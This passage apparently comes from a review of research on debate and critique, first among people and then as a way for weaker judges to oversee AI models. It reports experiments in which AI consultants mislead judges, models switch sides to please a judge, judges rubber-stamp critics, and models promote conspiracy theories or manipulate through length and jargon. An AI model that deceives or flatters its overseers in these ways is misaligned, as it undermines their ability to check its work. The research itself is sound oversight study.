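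Business researchers have been kinder to the devil's advocate, mainly because they compare him with having no critic at all. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company in one of three ways:

- Under consensus, the group simply talked until it agreed.
- Under devil's advocacy, half the group drew up a plan and the other half criticised it.
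- Under dialectical inquiry, the other half drew up a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

Raters judged the recommendations from both kinds of organised conflict to be better than those from consensus. Dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out the assumptions behind a plan. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again, which may be why consensus remains popular.

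Other researchers got different results. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions but took longer. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk concluded that devil's advocacy improves on simply taking an expert's advice, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent.

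An appointed critic therefore seems to be better than none and worse than one who sincerely disagrees. Schweiger's critics could point out flaws in a specific plan, which the group then had to address, whereas Nemeth's devil's advocate defended an unpopular opinion to people who were free to ignore him. Unlike Moshman and Geil's study, neither kind of experiment had an answer key to show whether a group was right. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and Schweiger relied on raters.

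### Agreeing on the test first

Scientists who disagree usually argue in print, with an article, a reply and a reply to the reply. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found these exchanges a waste of time and instead promoted adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together, often with the help of a neutral arbiter, and write down in advance what each expects it to show.

Daniel Kahneman tried adversarial collaboration with Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They disagreed about a famous puzzle in which Linda is a philosophy graduate who cares a lot about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig believed that this mistake disappears if you ask how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. He also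 thought that some people misread "bank tellers and feminists" as meaning everyone who was either. He proposed two clearer wordings, and Kahneman accepted his prediction for one of them but not the other.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) reported the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Asking about 100 women did not eliminate the mistake under any wording, which counted against Hertwig. When the researchers also removed some unrelated filler items from the list, the mistake disappeared with both of Hertwig's wordings, which was evidence against Kahneman's position. The two men still interpreted the findings differently, but they agreed about what had happened in the experiments and had learned that the filler items mattered.

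A much bigger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that you become conscious of something when your brain broadcasts it widely, and it gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly in a tightly connected region towards the back. Supporters of each theory agreed in advance on predictions that could count against their theory, and laboratories committed to neither theory ran the tests. The Cogitate Consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects and letters for up to a second and a half, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

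Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the image, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, and this was mostly missing too. Leading supporters of both theories kept defending them, but bystanders now knew of a specific problem with each, which is roughly the benefit Mill expected them to gain.

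The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in 2023 reading about the risk from AI, discussing it and questioning each other. Half were worried about AI, and the other half, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, were sceptical. The median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

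Each group could describe the other's position well by then, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The organisers also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds, and found none that either side expected to narrow the gap much. The groups were far closer on the probability of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%, so they disagreed mostly about how soon such outcomes might happen.

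### Why some of these arguments worked

Competition does not always stop people from learning, since the bidders in the auctions were competing and still learned to solve the four-card puzzle. They could change their answers when they saw they were wrong, and they earned more by doing so. But a tournament debater who sees that she is wrong has to keep arguing for the same side, and does better by hiding it.

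Being free to change your mind isn't enough either. The forecasters had that freedom, as well as sincere opinions, plenty of time and good manners, yet they barely changed their views. They lacked a way to check who was right. Leila can see in a few seconds that she would learn nothing from a K behind the 4, but nobody in 2023 could look up what AI would do by 2100. Kahneman and Hertwig were in between. They could not settle their dispute by thinking about it, but they could agree on an experiment that would produce an answer within months.

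Sincerity helps a dissenter get other people thinking, but it doesn't protect the dissenter from bias. The forensic experts presumably meant the scores they gave, but they formed their opinions after they knew who was paying. This suggests following Locke's advice to examine a question before taking a side on it, and there is some evidence that this helps. In a 1995 mock lawsuit that Schwardmann and colleagues include in their review, opponents predicted what the judge would award. The gap between their predictions was about $25,000 larger when they knew their sides before reading the case than when they read it first. A later replication found an effect about half as large. Locke's advice therefore holds up fairly well, but a debater who gets a motion and a side fifteen minutes before she speaks can't follow it.

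## Experiments on whether AI debate makes a judge more accurate

Researchers usually assign AI debaters a side, and they can count how often the judge is right. In most experiments so far, the debaters were ordinary language models told to argue, or people standing in for better models that didn't exist yet. They had not been trained on the judges' verdicts.

### A story the judge hasn't read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts such as old science-fiction stories. Most people get the hardest questions wrong after 45 seconds with the text but right with unlimited time. The debaters read the story and the judge doesn't, so the debaters know more even though the judge may be just as capable.

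The first experiments found that debate didn't help human judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a text write convincing arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. The arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the whole text choose between the answers. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

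Michael and colleagues let the judge ask questions and extend the debate. They recruited 12 of their 19 participants from New York University's debating team. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from one of these consultants.

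When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotes it had already used, and it was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. In consultancies, where it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. The experiment's scoring rule subtracts points for each extra round, and a judge who answers 50% at the start and stops scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where they would have scored better on average by answering 50% at the start.

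Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better arguments from GPT-4 Turbo by having it write 16 versions of each one and having another copy of the model pick the version most likely to persuade the judge. This time, debate clearly made the judge more accurate.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
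| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap between that judge and one with no help.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This fits Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But developers had already trained these models to be honest, and the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so a model without that training might lie better.

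### Debate as a search

Suppose the question is why a pilot leaves a space colony. One debater says he is frightened. The other quotes a line from page 20 in which he admits he can't afford another winter there. The judge now knows the answer, but could have learned it by reading page 20. The debaters, with opposite motives, have searched the story and found the sentences that matter. This is useful, but it differs from helping someone judge an argument that is too hard for them.

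Khan and colleagues removed the debaters' arguments to test how much they added. AI judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotes, less accurate with quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Letting debaters write any prose helped the one defending the wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said that they relied on the quotes too. In two-thirds of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater for the right answer had chosen its quotes badly.

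The opponent still matters in this kind of search, because a consultant arguing alone can leave out passages that contradict its answer. Judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates saw 3.5% of the story on average and were more accurate than judges of human consultancies, who saw 5.8%. However, the search works only if the judge can trust the quotes. If debaters could invent them, the one defending the wrong answer could make up quotes that supported it.

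Kenton, Siegel and colleagues repeated the comparison with other hidden articles. All but the weakest judge were again more accurate after a debate than when they answered with neither a debate nor the article. But every judge did best when it read the article, so debate is useful here only if the text is too long, secret or expensive to give to the judge.

### When nothing is hidden

Supporters hope that debate will also help a judge who has all the facts and can't work out what follows from them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this with questions in mathematics, science and logic that came with no article. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the results depended on the judge:

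- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better answering alone than after reading a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro did about equally well either way.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse after a debate.

These results suggest that debate helps only when the judge is weak enough to need help but still able to follow the arguments. That is plausible, but only four judges were tested, and the gains for those of middling strength were small. The researchers suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for these models, whose developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. If so, practice at judging might help. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference, and asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding, if anything, tended to make it less accurate.

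Debate beat consultancy on every task, with or without a hidden article, but the consultants could not choose which answer to defend.

### A consultant who has to be wrong

If a consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who believes everything it says will be right 50% of the time, even if the same model would answer nearly every question correctly when free to choose its answer.

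*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o argued about 121 claims concerning COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half sceptics, gave their opinions before and after. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies, in which they heard from a lone consultant. The mainstream judges were especially easy for a consultant to mislead, abandoning a correct answer in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

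But the 60% is an average of two very different numbers. Judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant was defending the truth, and about 37% of the time when it wasn't. If *x* is the share of questions on which the consultant is right, then:

- accuracy after consultancy ≈ 0.84*x* + 0.37(1 − *x*)

With *x* at a half, this gives the 60% that the experiment found. With *x* at 0.8, it gives about 75%, which is better than debate. On these figures, debate is better only if the consultant is right less than about 70% of the time. This is a rough guide, since judges might react differently to a consultant that had chosen its own side, and the consultant might make its mistakes on the questions that judges also find hardest.

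Assigning the answer at random is meant as a worst case. But Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) argues that it can be safe to let a system choose which answer to defend, even if it may want to mislead its overseers, provided that developers have trained it to be as convincing as possible. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other must argue against it. Judges believed the consultant almost as readily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In debates, they were much better at rejecting wrong choices, but they also rejected more right ones. Overall, judges were about equally accurate with either method on questions without a hidden article, and more accurate with open consultancy on questions with one.

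Which method is better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Someone asking for a restaurant's opening hours should probably just believe the AI. For a developer training a model, approving a wrong answer is worse than refusing a right one, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the model to produce more like it, whereas refusing a right answer only wastes some training.

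### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues designed their experiment around that developer. A judge decides whether a proposer's solution is correct, helped by a critic that can agree with the solution or dispute it. All three can see the whole problem. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. They used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

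They measured the judge by macro-F1. First take the right solutions. Let *h* be the number that the judge correctly approves, *f* the number of wrong solutions it approves, and *m* the number of right ones it rejects. Then:

- F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*)

The F1 for wrong solutions uses the same formula, with *h* as the number of correct rejections. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 75%, but its F1 is 0.86 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. A judge that approves 65 of the right solutions and rejects 15 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 80%, only five points higher, but a macro-F1 of 0.73.

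The table gives the change in macro-F1 (on a 0–100 scale) from adding a critic. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts in which the judge decided correctly, to see how often it worked anything out for itself. The last two columns give the range of those rates.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
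| Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions, mostly because accuracy with consultancy rose. Adding a second independent consultant did not eliminate the gap for this pair, so the critic's benefit came from more than extra computation.

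Where debate helped, the share of bad solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, without judges rejecting many more good ones. The critic could point to an input that made a program fail, or to an example in a puzzle that didn't fit the proposed rule.

### Checking the critic or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge has to check the criticism instead of summarising it. Every model they tested was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

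Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved and neither held for the two that didn't, so the experiment can't show which condition matters. If a critic is useless, a judge that ignores it hasn't necessarily missed anything. With only five pairs, the conditions might also be proxies for something simpler, such as the models' overall ability.

It is also unclear how much checking even the better judges did. When a useful critic took part, their scores came within three points of the critic's own. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (updated June 2026), says the judge is probably "just rubber stamping". For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to go wrong on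 hard problems.

If the judge mostly repeats the critic, the reason to keep paying for a judge instead of using the critic's verdict alone is that the critic may be untrustworthy. The critics in this experiment had no incentive to mislead, so it shows that a weak judge can benefit from an honest and more capable adviser, but not that the judge would notice if the adviser became dishonest.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable. On the pairs that improved, judges who saw only the solution and the first criticism reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One criticism seems to be enough for a single verdict. Training may be different, because Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that a further turn for the proposer helped when they trained debaters with a deliberately weakened judge.

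### What mathematics changed

The June update added mathematics problems for three of the pairs, and the results made the pattern less consistent. The gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on code, gained about 6 points on mathematics. Elasky and colleagues count this as a success, bringing the total to five successes out of eight. The full figures, again macro-F1 out of 100, include a tougher comparison with a judge who sees only the solution.

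| Task | Proposer and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One criticism | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
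| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On mathematics, letting the proposer defend its solution made every judge 7 to 11 points less accurate. The gpt-oss judge's gain from debate only made up for that loss, since it would have done just as well by reading the solution alone. Compared with reading the solution alone, debate clearly helped in four of the eight cases, and in one of those, the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, the gain shrinks from 15.5 points to 4.9.

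A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because consultancy makes judges say yes more often, which lowers macro-F1 even when the judges in both settings are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that the gains were too large for this to explain, and that debate still scored higher on a different measure, on which guessing always scores zero. But the gains look smaller in plain accuracy. For the larger Qwen pair, they were about 11 points on each set of puzzles, 8 on code and 2.5 on mathematics, where the gain in macro-F1 was 15.5 points.

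The other objection was that a critic who can agree isn't an opponent, so the method is a better way of marking solutions, not a test of adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version isn't adversarial.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

People often have opinions before a debate starts, unlike the judge of a programming problem, who has no particular wish for the program to work. Carro and colleagues looked for people who were mistaken about the little-known developments in their debates. For example, someone who believed that supersonic airliners never existed might assume that American policy on them in the 1970s must have been about research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated whether the policy was meant to restrict an existing market.

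The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions, and about half of the judges in each started with the wrong general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate and decided alone. Among those who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance.

The 16-point rise should be interpreted cautiously because this group started below 50% on questions with two possible answers. If everyone had simply guessed at random after the debate, accuracy would have risen by almost 9 points. With only about 90 people in the group, the final 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from random guessing. Another group, who read a debate before discussing it, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. A shift to guessing can't explain that rise, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they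 had run.

Judges were right more often when they felt sure after a debate. Counting only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. In Khan and colleagues' earlier experiments with hidden stories, verdicts at that level of confidence were also more accurate, and were right 94% of the time. An overseer could therefore accept the confident verdicts and check the others another way, as long as the debaters haven't learned to make judges confident in wrong answers.

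AI judges had less room to improve, since most of them could already answer the questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is too large a drop to be chance. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever belief it had started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, rising from 50.3% to 60.1%, but it still got most questions wrong when it had started with the false belief. This may be partly because the model was instructed both to keep to its role and to change its mind if the reasons were good enough.

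Weighted voting had produced the best results for people, and discussion afterwards did not improve them. The group that reached 63.0% after reading a debate scored 62.2% after discussing it. Adding two AI models to the discussion made no significant difference either. Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to agree on a verdict. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, but they had scored 61.3% before reading the debate, so debate and discussion together raised their accuracy by only three points.

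Khan and colleagues had more success with voting on their hidden stories. Combining up to six people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Individual judges had erred mostly because they missed a quote or saw badly chosen ones, and other judges, some of whom read different debates, could make up for that.

### When debate helped

In these experiments, debate helped when the debaters could give the judge something the judge lacked and could use, such as a line from a story or an input that broke a program. It did little for judges who could have answered just as well alone, and it sometimes made judges less accurate when they were too weak to follow it. The hidden-story results are probably the firmest for human judges, because two teams found a gain and it was large. They are also the easiest to explain without assuming that debate improves anyone's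 reasoning.

An overseer can't easily tell in advance whether the conditions hold. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic beats the judge on the kind of problem in question. That requires problems with known answers, which the people who most want to use debate don't have. They could test on easier problems and hope the result carries over, but on harder problems the critic may lose its advantage, or the judge may lose its ability to check.

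How much debate appears to help also depends largely on what it is compared with. Its advantage is largest over a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time. The advantage is smaller over a model that chooses its own answer, and on some tasks judges do no better with debate than with the solution alone.

Locke's alternative is for somebody to examine the whole question before taking a side. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment does something close to this, and it may have succeeded because a capable reader took a second look, which doesn't require a contest. A fair test would give the same judge two reports by the same critic, one written after it had reached its own conclusion and one written under instructions to attack. If the first report helped just as much, overseers would have little reason to use an opponent, at least while they can trust the critic. When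 they can't, an opponent that gains from finding a fault might still be useful, though it would also have a reason to invent one.

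## What sways a judge besides the truth

Many disputes can't be settled by a single piece of evidence, such as a line in a story or an input that breaks a program. The judge then has to choose between two plausible cases, and the length of a speech, its style or its place in the speaking order may sway her. Irving and colleagues expected the truth to keep an advantage even then. It could do so because judges find true claims more convincing, or because opponents expose false ones. Experiments with only one speaker show how much of the advantage comes from the judge.

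### A persuader with nobody to answer

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o got similar results. People also thought the model made stronger arguments when it promoted a theory.

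The truth did produce large changes of mind more often. When the model argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. What people said they would post online also changed much more after a model argued against a theory, even with models that shifted private belief about equally in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, a judge who has to sign her verdict might be harder to mislead than one who votes anonymously, but nobody in these experiments was judging a dispute.

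Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories stayed about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When asked to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in most conversations even without the accuracy instruction, so belief fell by 14 points. In both cases the protection came from the model's behaviour rather than the listener's judgement.

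Even the most accurate conversations raised belief in false theories, because a model can select true facts that suggest a false conclusion. An opponent should be especially useful here, since they can point out facts the model omitted, while a fact-checker has no false statement to correct.

AI models can also quickly produce facts, or things that look like facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the policies under discussion and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate fundraising test, AI raised the average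 donation from a £1 bonus by about 21p, compared with 7p for the canvassers.

The advantage seems to have come from volume. AI replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' suspicions that a speaker had made things up were almost unrelated to the speaker's actual share of inaccurate claims.

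In an AI debate, the opponent can write just as fast, so neither side has an advantage in volume. But a judge who can't check 37 claims won't be helped by 37 replies that also need checking. Word limits help, as does a rule that makes the debaters narrow their dispute to one point. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the persuasion had worn off by a follow-up five to ten months later, with AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. That doesn't help a judge who has to give a verdict straight away.

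What the listener already knows may matter too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of conversations in which a persuader disagreed with someone. If the person started out 50% confident, persuaders arguing for the truth were about 1 percentage point more successful than persuaders arguing for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. Some of the truth's advantage came from persuaders who conceded when they had to defend something false, which a determined liar wouldn't do. An overseer who needs a debate because she has no idea of the answer is in the same position as the people who started at 50%.

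### What an opposing argument adds

People who are free to look for contrary evidence often don't find it. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They were right about 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting its answers.

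Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. GPT-4 also wrote half the participants a list of questions to investigate so they could check its answer, but the list did not make them more accurate. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

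An opponent can at least provide the contradiction that these people failed to find. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* describes a preliminary experiment in which 192 people questioned an AI model about similar problems. The half who first read AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone again scored 75%.

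Reading both arguments made people rely less on the model. On average, someone who started at 50% would have ended up about 74% sure of the model's answer if they had read both sides, and about 83% sure if they hadn't. People who read both sides did better on the questions the model got wrong, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate overall, presumably because they also trusted the model less when it was right. Neither argument replied to the other, so this was not a full debate.

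Replying to specific claims can have a much larger effect. After their model had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving it about 6 points lower than before the first conversation. In the second experiment, one participant was initially 49% sure that the government was controlling people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. This rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

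This is close to the best case for an opponent. The researchers had told the participants which speaker had lied, and the liar couldn't respond. In a debate, the judge has to work out who is lying, and the liar can accuse the honest side of lying.

### Pockets and heel marks

Liu and colleagues tested whether style can sway people who hear both sides. Their AI debaters argued about four detective stories. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The thief is a guest whose pointed heels left marks in the thick carpet, but one debater accuses a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets.

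In every debate, each side set the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal. The researchers produced one plain debate per story, then had a model rewrite one side's case and rebuttal using one of four manipulations:

- **Anchoring.** The speaker keeps returning to facts from the opening speech, so that the judge sees everything else in terms of them.
- **Fallacies.** The speaker relies on a bad form of reasoning, such as presenting two options as the only ones.
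- **Jargon.** The speaker uses technical or legal terms that add nothing to the argument.
- **Length.** The speaker uses more words than necessary and adds another supporting reason.

The researchers applied each manipulation to the true side and to the false side, in two versions. With the four plain debates, this made 68 in total, and each of the 369 participants judged one.

On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four had a statistically significant effect alone, and the study was too small to show which works best.

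| Manipulation | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The average gain of 8.6 points may not apply to every speaker. Judges chose the first speaker's side 67% of the time when the first speaker used a manipulation and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. The 8.6 points are half of that gap. But judges chose the first speaker's side 71% of the time in plain debates, so the first speaker did no better with a manipulation than in a plain debate. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the lack of a gain could be due to chance.

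The manipulations also didn't make judges less accurate overall, because they helped the true side as often as the false one. With or without them, judges were right about 51% of the time, no better than chance. The cases were hard, partly because the researchers chose the innocent character that readers of the original story most suspected as the second suspect. Nobody judged the stories without a debate, so we can't tell how the debates affected accuracy. The study shows a weakness in debate, but not that debate is worse than the alternatives.

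Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect. Six AI judges read each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The result therefore shows what a speech chosen this way can do, not how much an ordinary long or jargon-filled speech would move people.

More importantly for debate, the opponent had no chance to object to the manipulation. The researchers changed only one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent rebutted a version of the argument that the judge never saw. A real opponent could have said that the long speech was padded or that the jargon meant nothing. The experiment shows that style can affect a judge who hears both sides, but it didn't test whether an opponent could cancel the effect by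 pointing out the manipulation.

Pointing out a manipulation might help judges resist it. Only 30% of the people who judged manipulated debates could say afterwards which side had used manipulation. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the rest chose it 63% of the time. But they were asked after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. About half of the people who judged debates without manipulation also reported bias, so an opponent could probably persuade a judge to see manipulation where there wasn't any.

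Neither confidence nor experience made judges more accurate. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, whereas in the debates about hidden stories, confident verdicts were more reliable. Judges who said they were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew little about them.

Relying on physical evidence looked more promising, at least in the necklace story. Among the people who explained their verdict there, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. One person who got it wrong wrote that the colonel's pockets were a better clue than the marks in the carpet. But in a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Telling judges to look for physical evidence would help only when that evidence is decisive.

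### Questions without an agreed answer

People want help not only with questions that have a known answer, such as who the culprit is in a detective story, but also with moral and political questions that have none. On such questions, an honest debater argues for what it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models do this, and whether they argue better when they do. They treated a model as believing an answer if it kept giving that answer when they repeated and reworded the question. Of the 300 questions tested, all four debaters were consistent on 145. One question was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

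Before some of the debates, the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model, and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. All four models often abandoned their own answer for the one the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Expecting an opponent didn't reliably prevent switching. Two models switched more often when they would be debating, and the other two when they would be arguing alone. This is a reason to assign sides, since doing so guarantees that somebody will defend the answer the judge doesn't want to hear.

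The experiment can't show whether flattering the judge would have worked, because the actual judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. With this judge, all four debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation is that Haiku favored the same answers as the debaters, as models with similar training might. The debaters would then have won more often when defending those answers, however well they argued. Haiku did choose the same answer to a given question in about 85% of debates, regardless of which debater defended it.

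The ratings of the arguments fit this explanation. Carro and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own view, without being told which was which. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Mill expected people who believed their case to argue it better, but when these models argued for their own view, GPT-5 rated their arguments lower, and they still won more often. Either Haiku mostly voted for the answer it already favored, or its votes depended on qualities other than the ones GPT-5 rated. An opponent can't do much about the first problem, since Haiku had already seen the other side's best arguments.

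### The first word and the last

Kant observed that whichever side makes the last attack will win. When Carro and colleagues had models debate in turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. The second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before writing its own, and nobody replied to its final speech.

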